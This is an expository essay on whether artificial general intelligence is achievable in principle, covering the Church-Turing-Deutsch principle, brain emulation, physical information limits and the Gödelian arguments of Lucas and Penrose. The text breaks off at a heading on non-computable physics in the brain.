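# Whether artificial general intelligence is achievable in principle

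## What does it mean to say that general intelligence is achievable in principle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do, including learning tasks that nobody built it for. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002. It contrasts with AI that does one kind of job, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Whether people could build an AGI is a separate question from when they will, and it is much older than the term. Most AI researchers have expected the answer to be yes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose are among the best known of those who have argued that it is no.

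### Performance and consciousness

Judging a machine by what it does goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of computing machines in the 1930s. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) found the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to argue about and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

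Turing's imitation game uses typed messages so that appearance and physical ability don't affect the result. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The word "cognitive" in the definition of AGI has the same purpose. Turing also saw that a machine might think well but lose the game because it thought so differently from a human. Winning is therefore much better evidence that a machine can think than losing is that it can't. Unlike a machine playing the game, an AGI has to do the work but does not have to pass for a person.

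The definition is imprecise because it says "most or all", and some people hold that the AI systems of 2026 already meet it. The stricter reading, "all", is the useful one for asking what is possible in principle, since a machine that could do all of the work could also do most of it.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study of how one might copy a human brain into software, lists separate success criteria for a copy that can fill a social role, for example by performing every task in a normally human job, and for a copy that has subjective mental states. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that only the second required a strong metaphysical assumption, multiple realizability, which is the thesis that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental state. A person can therefore doubt that a computer could ever feel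 anything and still accept that it could do an accountant's work.

### The Dartmouth conjecture

The classic statement that such a machine is possible comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. On that basis, it proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

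The sentence claims both that intelligence can be described precisely and that a machine can simulate anything that can be described this way. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks that a good doctor's ability to recognize a sick patient will never reduce to rules rejects the first claim. Someone who thinks that the brain follows exact laws that no computer could simulate accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

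On a strong reading, people must be able to write the description down. On a weaker one, a description only has to exist, even if it is a working program that nobody can understand. Turing had already allowed for the weaker reading by accepting that engineers might use largely experimental methods to build a working machine whose operation they could not satisfactorily describe.

How much the claim about machines amounts to depends on what counts as "precise", and here the theory of computation helps.

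### Algorithms and universal computers

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so exact that a person can follow them without using judgement, such as the method children learn at school for adding long numbers. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations of this kind for a living. Turing's model was a human computer with a book of rules, no authority to depart from them, and an unlimited supply of paper.

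A Turing machine is this clerk reduced to the essentials. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step, the rules use the current state and the symbol under the head to determine what the machine writes in the cell, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts with its head over the rightmost digit. If the cell holds a 0 or is blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. If the cell holds a 1, the machine writes 0, moves the head one cell to the left and applies the same rules again. Given 1011, it changes the last two 1s to 0s and then the 0 to a 1, which leaves 1100.

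A table of rules is a string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape. A universal computer takes another machine's table as part of its input and then does, step by step, what that machine would have done. It can run any program, given enough time and memory. Turing concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job, because one digital computer can do them all with the right program for each. The material does not matter either. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for the Analytical Engine used wheels and cards, and Turing cited it to argue that computers and nervous systems are only superficially alike in both using electricity.

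The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The converse is easy to show because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes, a person can work through a Turing machine's program without any insight or ingenuity.

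Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, review the evidence for the thesis. Nobody has found a counterexample, despite sustained attempts, and four definitions of calculability that logicians proposed independently in 1936 turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Turing also argued more directly from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance, shift attention only so far in one step, and change at most one symbol at a time. The clerk also has a finite number of states of mind and acts only on the current state and the symbols in view. A Turing machine can mimic every step of anyone who works within those limits. Whether this amounts to a proof is disputed, because the thesis ties an informal idea to an exact one. Some logicians now think a proof is possible, but Turing thought that every argument for the thesis ultimately appeals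 to intuition, and Copeland and Shagrir agree.

The thesis covers only what a clerk can calculate by following fixed rules, though people often apply it to minds as well. It implies nothing about the brain unless we also assume that what the brain does is, or is equivalent to, this kind of calculation. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, including brains, is a separate and stronger claim that needs its own support.

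Some tasks can be described exactly even though no algorithm can carry them out. One is telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

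In the Dartmouth conjecture, "precisely described" therefore has to mean described as a procedure. The claim that a machine can simulate anything described this way is then close to the Church-Turing thesis and fairly secure. The conjecture depends mainly on whether intelligence can be described as a procedure.

### Five meanings of "possible"

People who argue about whether AGI is possible often mean different things by "possible", and these meanings can be ordered from weaker to stronger. For example, a proof that a procedure for general intelligence exists would not show that anyone could use it.

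| Meaning of "possible" | What it amounts to for AGI |
|---|---|
| Allowed by physics | No law of nature rules out a physical system with general intelligence |
| Computable | Some program would produce the result, however long it took |
| Tractable | A program would do so with time and memory that do not explode as the problem grows |
| Obtainable | People could find the program, by theory, measurement, search or training |
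| Affordable | Someone could pay to find it and run it |

People are the evidence that physics allows general intelligence, unless thinking is the work of an immaterial soul, an objection that Turing considered and rejected. To say that a program could produce general intelligence is a further claim, because physics may allow things that no program can do. For example, if physics allows a device that produces random digits endlessly, no program could do the same, since Church showed that such sequences are uncomputable.

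Chess shows that a problem can be computable but still out of reach. The rules bring every game to an end, so a program could in principle play perfectly by marking every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw, then working back one move at a time to the opening. Programmers have done this for positions with seven pieces or fewer, but the full game has something like 10^44 legal positions. A machine that processed a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^26 seconds, roughly two hundred million times the age of the universe. McCarthy and colleagues made the general point in their proposal that if a machine can check answers to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order, but that this method is hopelessly inefficient.

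The arithmetic shows only that computers can't play perfect chess by exhaustive search. Programs that play very good moves rather than perfect ones beat the world champion on ordinary hardware. Any proof that some part of intelligence is intractable calls for the same caution, because people do few things perfectly and AGI only has to match them.

The gap between a program existing in principle and people being able to find it is harder to measure. Turing asked whether an "imaginable" digital computer, given enough storage and speed and "an appropriate programme", could play the imitation game well. Even if it could, someone would still have to find the program. McCarthy and colleagues thought that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but they said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what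 we have".

Sandberg and Bostrom made similar separations for brain copying. They noted that even if a Turing machine could compute everything a brain does, the computation might not be feasible. They therefore listed as separate assumptions that brain activity is computable (or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour), that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to model them, and that a practically realizable computer could run the model. They used price only in forecasting, to estimate the earliest date at which a given kind of copy could exist for a given sum. That seems right, since cost mostly affects when AGI might arrive, and "achievable in principle" extends down the ladder as far as "obtainable".

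### Simulation and emulation

McCarthy and colleagues used "simulate" for any way of getting a machine to do what intelligence does. Writers on brain copying use it more narrowly. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. For example, software that emulates an old computer copies the bits in its memory and the way the processor changes them, but not the currents in its circuits.

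Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation strictly. A system has an internal state *x* that changes by a rule *f* as inputs *I* arrive, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its outputs are *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. The model simulates the system if, given a matching start and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f* after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a chaotic system could meet this standard for long, because tiny differences at the start grow until the two histories diverge, and three neurons are enough to produce chaos. For brains, they therefore suggest a less strict test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original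 might well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a diary. If someone trained a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, on one person's diary, the model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The report explains that a diary contains far less information than one would need to determine the state of the writer's brain.

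This thought experiment is about copying a particular person. By the strict definition, the diary model is not even a good simulation of the writer, since it gives wrong outputs once the questions go beyond what the diary covers. The example leaves open how well a model would do if it learned from the writing of millions of people and had no particular person to copy.

Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum conditions for a model to count as a brain emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, the model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections), distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a simple spiking unit, and run at the time scale on which real neurons fire. They treat accuracy as a separate measurement, so a model could meet every condition and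 still be a poor likeness of the brain.

### Three claims to test

The definition of AGI does not call for emulation. A faithful copy of a brain would qualify, and so would a machine that did the same work by quite different means. The case that AGI is achievable in principle comes down to three claims:

- A suitable program exists, one that would do the cognitive work people do and that a physically possible machine could run in a reasonable time.
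- People can obtain that program, whether or not they understand why it works.
- More than one route leads to it, a route being an engineering approach such as brain emulation, trained neural networks or artificial evolution.

General intelligence is achievable in principle if even one route to it can succeed. Having several routes matters because each is open to doubt. If nobody can ever scan a brain finely enough to copy it, training a neural network could still work, unless the two approaches share a deeper weakness.

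## Do the laws of physics imply that a computer could do what a brain does?

The most general argument that a program for general intelligence exists comes from physics, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how thinking works. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made it in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. The Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version. Deutsch wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. By this he meant that, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer could reproduce whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, in as much detail as anyone wants.

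Applied to the brain, the argument runs as follows:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. Therefore some program would make a universal computer respond as a brain responds.

Brains do the cognitive work that people do, so a computer running this program would be an AGI.

The premise about the brain is the less controversial one. A brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and consists of ordinary atoms. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that some part of the mind lies outside physics. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on the premise about computers, which is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

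### What Deutsch proved in 1985

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can calculate. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) turned it into a claim about nature: a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system".

Finitely realizable systems include any object someone could experiment on. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion has a finite description. A simulation is perfect if, given equivalent inputs, every possible result has the same probability for the machine as for the original, so no experiment on the outputs could tell them apart. Their internal workings can differ, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms this is simulation, not emulation.

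Deutsch described a machine that might meet this standard, a universal quantum computer. Its memory consists of two-state units now called qubits. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a combination of the two. Each value has a number attached, called an amplitude, and the amplitudes determine the probability of reading a 0 or a 1. The machine can do everything a Turing machine can, plus eight simple operations on single qubits. Deutsch sketched a proof that programs built from these operations can produce, to any desired accuracy, any change that quantum theory allows in an isolated group of qubits.

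Deutsch used thermodynamics to extend the result from "as accurately as one likes" to "perfectly". No finite process can cool an object to absolute zero, so every real object exchanges some heat with its surroundings and behaves a little randomly. Deutsch showed that any such noisy behaviour equals a weighted mixture of behaviours that the computer can produce, so the computer can match it exactly by choosing among them at random with the right weights. This works for every system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly, one with a finite number of states that a measurement could tell apart.

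This is a mathematical result about quantum theory. The principle is a conjecture about nature, because it also requires every finite object in the universe to be a system of this kind. In 1985 Deutsch claimed only that quantum theory is "compatible" with the principle. He wrote that the question of whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better.

Deutsch was less cautious later. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?*, a blog post about the full *Aeon* essay, notes that he claimed there to have proved the universality of computation in the 1980s. The blogger objects that he had proved it for quantum computation, a broader notion than Turing's. This difference matters less than the one between the theorem and the conjecture. A universal quantum computer can calculate the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, and an ordinary computer can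 work out the probabilities of its results to any accuracy. No ordinary machine can produce, even approximately, the quantum correlations between measurements on separate outputs that have no contact with each other, but no known cognitive task depends on these correlations.

### The cost of an exact simulation

Simulating a large quantum system exactly takes an ordinary computer an enormous amount of computation. Measuring two qubits can give 00, 01, 10 or 11, so a full description of their state needs four amplitudes, one for each outcome. Each extra qubit doubles the number, so *n* qubits need about 2^*n* amplitudes. Ten qubits need 1,024, and three hundred need about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

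A brain contains something like 10^26 atoms, so an ordinary computer could track its full quantum state in this way in principle, but nowhere near in practice. A quantum computer would not have to store the list, because *n* qubits can hold the state of *n* two-state systems. It would still need at least as many qubits as the brain has atoms, even if each atom counted as just one two-state system.

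Simulating a brain would take that much computation only if thinking depends on the brain's full quantum state. Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually based on signals between neurons instead. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second as a reasonable range, and the largest supercomputers already exceed 10^18. If such figures are roughly right, a brain simulation is tractable. But physics alone can't show that they are right, because only research in neuroscience can show how much of the brain's detail matters. Deutsch's argument supports the claim that a brain is computable, but it doesn't establish whether simulating one is tractable.

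The brain works in real time on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so physics allows a small, low-power device to have general intelligence. An ordinary computer might still need far more time and memory to match it.

### How much information a brain can hold

Deutsch's theorem covers the brain only if the brain's state space is finite-dimensional. The main reason to think so is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who published it in 1981. It is an upper limit on the information *I*, in bits, that a sphere of radius *R* can contain if its total energy is *E*:

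*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

Here *c* is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and *E* includes the energy equivalent of the sphere's mass. Bekenstein's reasoning used black holes, whose entropy grows with their surface area. If a box could hold much more entropy than the bound allows, lowering it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Deutsch relied on a related limit, that a system enclosed by a surface of area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4ħ*G*) distinguishable states, where *G* is the gravitational constant. He added the condition that black-hole thermodynamics is trustworthy.

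An archived version of Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* calculates that a brain of 1.5 kilograms, treated as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, can contain at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, which means it has fewer than about 10^(7.8 × 10^41) possible states. This upper limit is more than 10^27 times the highest estimate in *Artificial Stupidity*, which discusses human cognitive limits and puts the brain's storage capacity between 10^10 and 10^15 bits. Assuming one bit for each of the brain's roughly 10^14 connections between neurons gives a figure within that range.

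Even a limit this loose is useful, because it shows that the brain is finite without relying on a theory of how the brain works. Suppose that a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states, and that we care about its inputs and outputs only to some fixed accuracy over a human lifetime. Then a finite table could list how likely each response is after each possible history of inputs, and a computer can look up entries in any finite table. The table would be absurdly large and nobody could fill it in, but it shows that a program can exist even if nobody knows the laws behind the behaviour it reproduces.

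The bound doesn't show which bits matter to thinking, how to measure them or how fast a simulation would run. It also doesn't give brains an advantage over machines. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) uses the same bound to cap the number of memory states that a computer of a given size and energy can have.

*Universe creation on a computer* disputes that a limit on entropy implies a finite number of states, arguing that a system could have infinitely many states in a state space of finite volume. If so, a finite number of bits might not capture the brain's state exactly. But if no experiment could tell two states apart, the brain behaves the same way in both, and an AGI has to match only the behaviour.

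### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar case that requires less precision. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued from three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concluded that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. He used "emulation" to mean a system that models the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce "approximate patterns of behavior".

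Chalmers used the word "machine" for any complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Physics and biology directly support the premise that the brain is a machine in this sense, as every other organ seems to be. To deny this, an opponent would have to say that something nonphysical moves the brain's matter. Chalmers has sympathy for some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence for this kind. He did not regard the matter as entirely settled.

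Physics only partly supports the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers argued that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and that simulating them would be enough to emulate any machine. This is an approximate version of Deutsch's principle. But to emulate a brain, people must also learn what to put into the simulation and build a computer that can run it. For this, Chalmers relied on the steady progress of biology and technology, to which he saw no limit. His expectation may be reasonable, but it is an extrapolation from the history of science and does not follow from any law of physics.

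The premise that an emulation would be AI is true largely by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of the argument. Defining AGI by the work it can do has the same effect.

Chalmers also answered people who, like Roger Penrose, think the brain uses physical processes that no algorithm can capture. He said engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. It might not be a computer in the ordinary sense, but it could still be an AGI. If Penrose were right, Deutsch's argument would fail for ordinary computers, but that would not show that AGI is impossible.

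### The principle is unproven

Deutsch compared his principle to the conservation of energy. No single experiment can refute either, but physicists would abandon either one if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He said such a theory might predict a device that could settle within a fixed time a question that no algorithm can settle, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. Logic does not rule out such a device. He pointed out that we can do arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

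Nobody has found a device of this kind, in the brain or anywhere else. The argument for AGI also requires only that brains obey the principle, which they might do even if some exotic object near a black hole violated it. A brain would violate it in a way that mattered only if thinking depended on physics that no computer can simulate, and present theories give no sign of this in warm, wet tissue. Well-tested physics therefore strongly supports the conclusion that a computer could do what a brain does, but doesn't prove it.

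### Continuous quantities

In classical physics, quantities such as position and voltage vary continuously, and an exact value can need infinitely many decimal places. A Turing machine starts with a finite string of symbols. A continuous system has more possible states than there are finite strings, so no Turing machine can perfectly simulate every state. This was one of Deutsch's reasons for turning to quantum theory. A finite-dimensional quantum system also has continuously varying amplitudes, but a measurement can distinguish only a finite number of results.

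Even if brains are effectively classical, the objection is much weaker because brains are noisy. If the random motion of molecules constantly changes a neuron's voltage in the third decimal place, no reliable ability can depend on the twentieth, because the noise would scramble it. A simulation that keeps ten decimal places and adds realistic noise therefore loses nothing the brain could have used.

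Deutsch took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that the digits of a single physical constant could in principle contain the answers to questions that no algorithm can settle. A brain that somehow read a thousand of these digits would know things that nobody could have calculated. But a program containing the same digits would have the same knowledge, and such a program would exist even if no one knew which digits to write into it.

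### Chaos

If a brain is chaotic, a tiny error in a simulation of it grows quickly. Suppose the error starts at one part in 10^12 and doubles every tenth of a second. After forty doublings, or four seconds, it is as large as the quantity being simulated. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only about a second. If brains are like this, no simulation could predict for long what a particular person will do.

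An AGI doesn't have to make that prediction. Even a brain restarted from the same state would not repeat its history, because the random motion of its molecules would differ the second time. A simulation therefore only has to behave like a possible brain, which is the point of Sandberg and Bostrom's noise test. Deutsch's definition of a perfect simulation similarly requires the same probabilities, not the same events. An accountant might start with a different invoice if a few molecules in her brain had moved differently, but the accounts would still balance, since she could not do the job if her arithmetic changed with every such movement.

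This reply applies to errors in the starting state, but not to errors in the laws that a model uses. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, yet a good model of the atmosphere produces realistic seasons and storms. A model with the wrong physics could produce a climate that no planet would have. Similarly, a brain model with badly wrong rules would not behave like any possible brain. Chaos does not rule out a correct program, but it may make one harder to find, because small mistakes in the rules can have large effects.

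### The body and the world

A brain does not do tasks such as accounting on its own. It depends on hormones and senses, and it learns to speak from other people. In Deutsch's proof, a system's surroundings act roughly as a heat bath, a source of random disturbance, which is a poor model of the influence of a family or a school.

But his principle also applies to larger systems, so if the body matters, the simulation can include it. *Genesis*, a paper on cosmology, puts the Bekenstein bound for anything with the size and mass of a human being at about 2.6 × 10^45 bits, which is a thousand times the figure for the brain but still finite. It also reports that the bound is probably at least a hundred times too high.

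The simulation need not include the world, because a computer can receive real sounds and images and reply through a speaker, a keyboard or a robot. A copy of an adult's brain would start with whatever that adult had learned, while a copy of a newborn's would need an upbringing. A simulation connected to the real world has to keep up with it, but the principle doesn't guarantee that it will run fast enough. A simulation that took a century to reproduce one second of brain activity could not hold a conversation, even if it computed every response correctly.

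Conscious Entities raises a different problem, with describing the world. No description in terms of atoms covers every possible vehicle or game, since almost anything can serve as a vehicle and what counts as a game depends on people's purposes. The blogger concludes that computation may be less universal than Deutsch claimed. This would be a serious difficulty for a programmer who had to define "game" in terms of atoms, but a brain simulation needs only a description of one brain. People recognise games without such a definition, and if the simulation responded as a person's brain does, it would call the same things games.

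The blogger also argues that recognition cannot follow rules, because one must first recognise the things the rules apply to. In a simulation, the rules apply to numbers that stand for the states of atoms or neurons. The computer can update those numbers without recognising a dog, just as a neuron can fire without recognising one.

### Existence and discovery

If the argument is sound, at least one program would make a universal computer behave like a possible human brain, but the argument gives no way to find that program. Nobody could find it by trying every program, because there are about 10^301 programs that are a thousand bits long, and any program that simulated a brain would be far longer.

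Writing the simulation directly would require learning the brain's structure and rules at whatever level of detail matters. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that people will never be able to build the necessary mathematical models. Finding some other program with the same abilities would require either a theory of intelligence or a method of search or training that works without one. Deutsch thought that a new theory had to come first. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School reproduced, he was certain that the program exists and that nobody in 2012 was any better at writing it than Turing would have been.

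## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds can do what machines cannot?

The best-known argument that people can do something no program can starts from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the argument succeeded, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle would be false of brains, and no digital computer could do all the cognitive work that people do.

A formal system consists of axioms (starting statements) and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that for every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence about whole numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove.

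He did this by giving every sentence and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove by arithmetic that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the negation of G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and since this is what G(F) states, G(F) is true.

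G(F) is also equivalent to the statement that a certain program never stops. The program works through all of F's theorems and stops only if it finds a contradiction.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and types of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
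2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. Therefore we can do something that the machine can't.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have its own Gödel sentence. A machine that added such sentences automatically would have one too, because the rule for adding them would be part of its system. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first specify a machine, and Lucas then finds the Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove.

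Turing had already answered this objection in 1950. He noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outdoes a machine in this way has beaten only that machine, not all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine. That is a fair point, but Lucas also conceded that the question the machine can't answer is "rather niggling, even trivial", and that engineers might one day simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour. A machine that matched people in everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would fail the strictest definition of AGI on a minor point, but could still do jobs such as accounting.

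### Can we see that G(F) is true?

Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too, as Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. But F cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. To outdo the machine, people would have to know that F is consistent.

We can be fairly confident that some formal systems are consistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated Penrose in 2016, said in *Can computers become conscious?* that he would bet his left leg on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The usual axioms of set theory also seemed consistent to him, but he had no idea whether they would remain so if he added an axiom about an extremely large kind of infinity. He reaches such judgements by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem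 does not rule out a program doing the same.

If a system captured everything a mathematician can do, its consistency would be much harder to judge. Chalmers noted that it might be as complex as the brain, in which case nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it was consistent. Neuroscientists might discover which system it was by studying brains, but they would be using information from outside the system. A machine that received the same information could also draw conclusions that its original axioms did not support.

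Lucas later put the burden on his opponent, saying in a 1996 talk that a model of the mind "fails at the first examination" if its proponent can't vouch for its consistency (quoted in Anand, *The Mechanist's Challenge*). But an engineer can have good evidence that a model is reliable, such as a long record of correct answers, without a proof. If that evidence entitles Lucas to accept G(F), it also entitles a machine with the same evidence to accept it.

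According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Gödel himself concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every Turing machine or some truths of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the mind was superior, but the theorem leaves both possibilities open.

### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent system can prove. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones.

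Lucas answered that in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, but people don't assert every statement, and they drop contradictions when they notice them. He therefore compared human inconsistency to the occasional malfunction of a consistent machine, and held that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

This answer wrongly equates the rules a machine runs on with rules of proof. A computer could follow the rules of a brain simulation exactly while the simulated person said something false, contradicted herself or changed her mind. Chalmers made a similar point about neural networks, whose workings do not divide neatly into axioms and rules of inference.

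The ability to retract statements also matters more than Lucas allowed. A machine could state, for every possible program, that the program never stops. It could then run all the programs a little at a time and withdraw the statement for each one that stops. It would eventually withdraw every false statement and never withdraw a true one. For every consistent formal system, the statements it never withdraws would therefore include one equivalent to that system's Gödel sentence. But the machine can't determine at any moment which of its remaining statements it will never withdraw. Mathematicians who trust a set of axioms until someone finds a contradiction are in much the same position.

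### Penrose's strengthened argument

Roger Penrose tried to avoid the problem of inspecting F. His 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* contained a new argument, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to critics. It concerns an idealised mathematician who has all the methods of proof that humans could in principle use. "I am F" is short for the claim that F captures all these methods, and a system is sound if it proves only truths. The mathematician reasons:

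1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F plus the statement "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just reached G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to do whatever I can do on that supposition.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers regarded this as a much better argument than Lucas's, because it doesn't require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. He thought its flaw was assuming that we know for certain that we are sound. To show this, he derived a similar contradiction without assuming that the mind is a computer. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would notice that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. If I am certain that my beliefs are never contradictory, I conclude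 that I do not believe S. But that conclusion is S, so I do believe S. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but can't know it with certainty.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if we consider only statements of the form "this computation never stops". A being could assert all the true statements of this form, and no false ones, while privately recognising that it was always right. S does not have this form, so the being would never have to assert it. Penrose's argument needs only G(F′), which does have this form.

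The reply is a good one, since within these limits the contradiction depends on the assumption that the mathematician is a computer. But it also still depends on the mathematician's certainty that they are sound. Anyone who thinks minds are computers can give up that certainty rather than the assumption. There is some reason to do so, because mathematicians have been confidently wrong about basic principles. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

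Penrose accepted that mathematicians make errors but said that they can correct them, and that doing so requires an ideal standard that people can somehow perceive. He wrote that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse. But science can work as long as the mathematics it uses is reliable, even if no one is certain that every method of proof humans could ever come to accept is sound.

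*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) raises another difficulty. Penrose's kind of argument is meant to show that people do something no algorithm can do, but it uses a procedure that is itself an algorithm: it takes the description of any machine and produces a sentence that defeats it. The paper concludes that there must be an error somewhere but does not identify it. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose not fully convincing but disagree about what is wrong with them.

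### An algorithm nobody could recognise

None of these arguments rules out the possibility that mathematicians follow an algorithm too complicated for them to recognise as sound. Penrose admitted that this was logically possible but found it very implausible. He argued that natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for advanced mathematics, because our remote ancestors had no use for one. He thought it could have favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics.

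Aaronson replied that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose's alternative also supports his side only if understanding is already known to be non-computable. If a program can have a general ability to understand, evolution could have produced that ability, with mathematics as a by-product.

Penrose also argued that AI researchers could not answer him by saying that their machine's algorithm is unknowable, because they would know the procedure that produced the machine, even if it involved training a neural network. He said that one could use that procedure to construct the formal system that the machine represents. But knowing a network's training procedure does not show that everything the network will ever assert is true.

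The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that some program could reproduce everything a person says and does in a lifetime, much as in the argument from a finite table of responses. Penrose agreed that a table of stored answers could in principle handle any question, but said that whoever filled it in would need understanding to get the answers right. His reply does not rule out a program that matches what real people do, because the Gödelian arguments concern an ideal mathematician with unlimited time.

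### Non-computable physics in the brain

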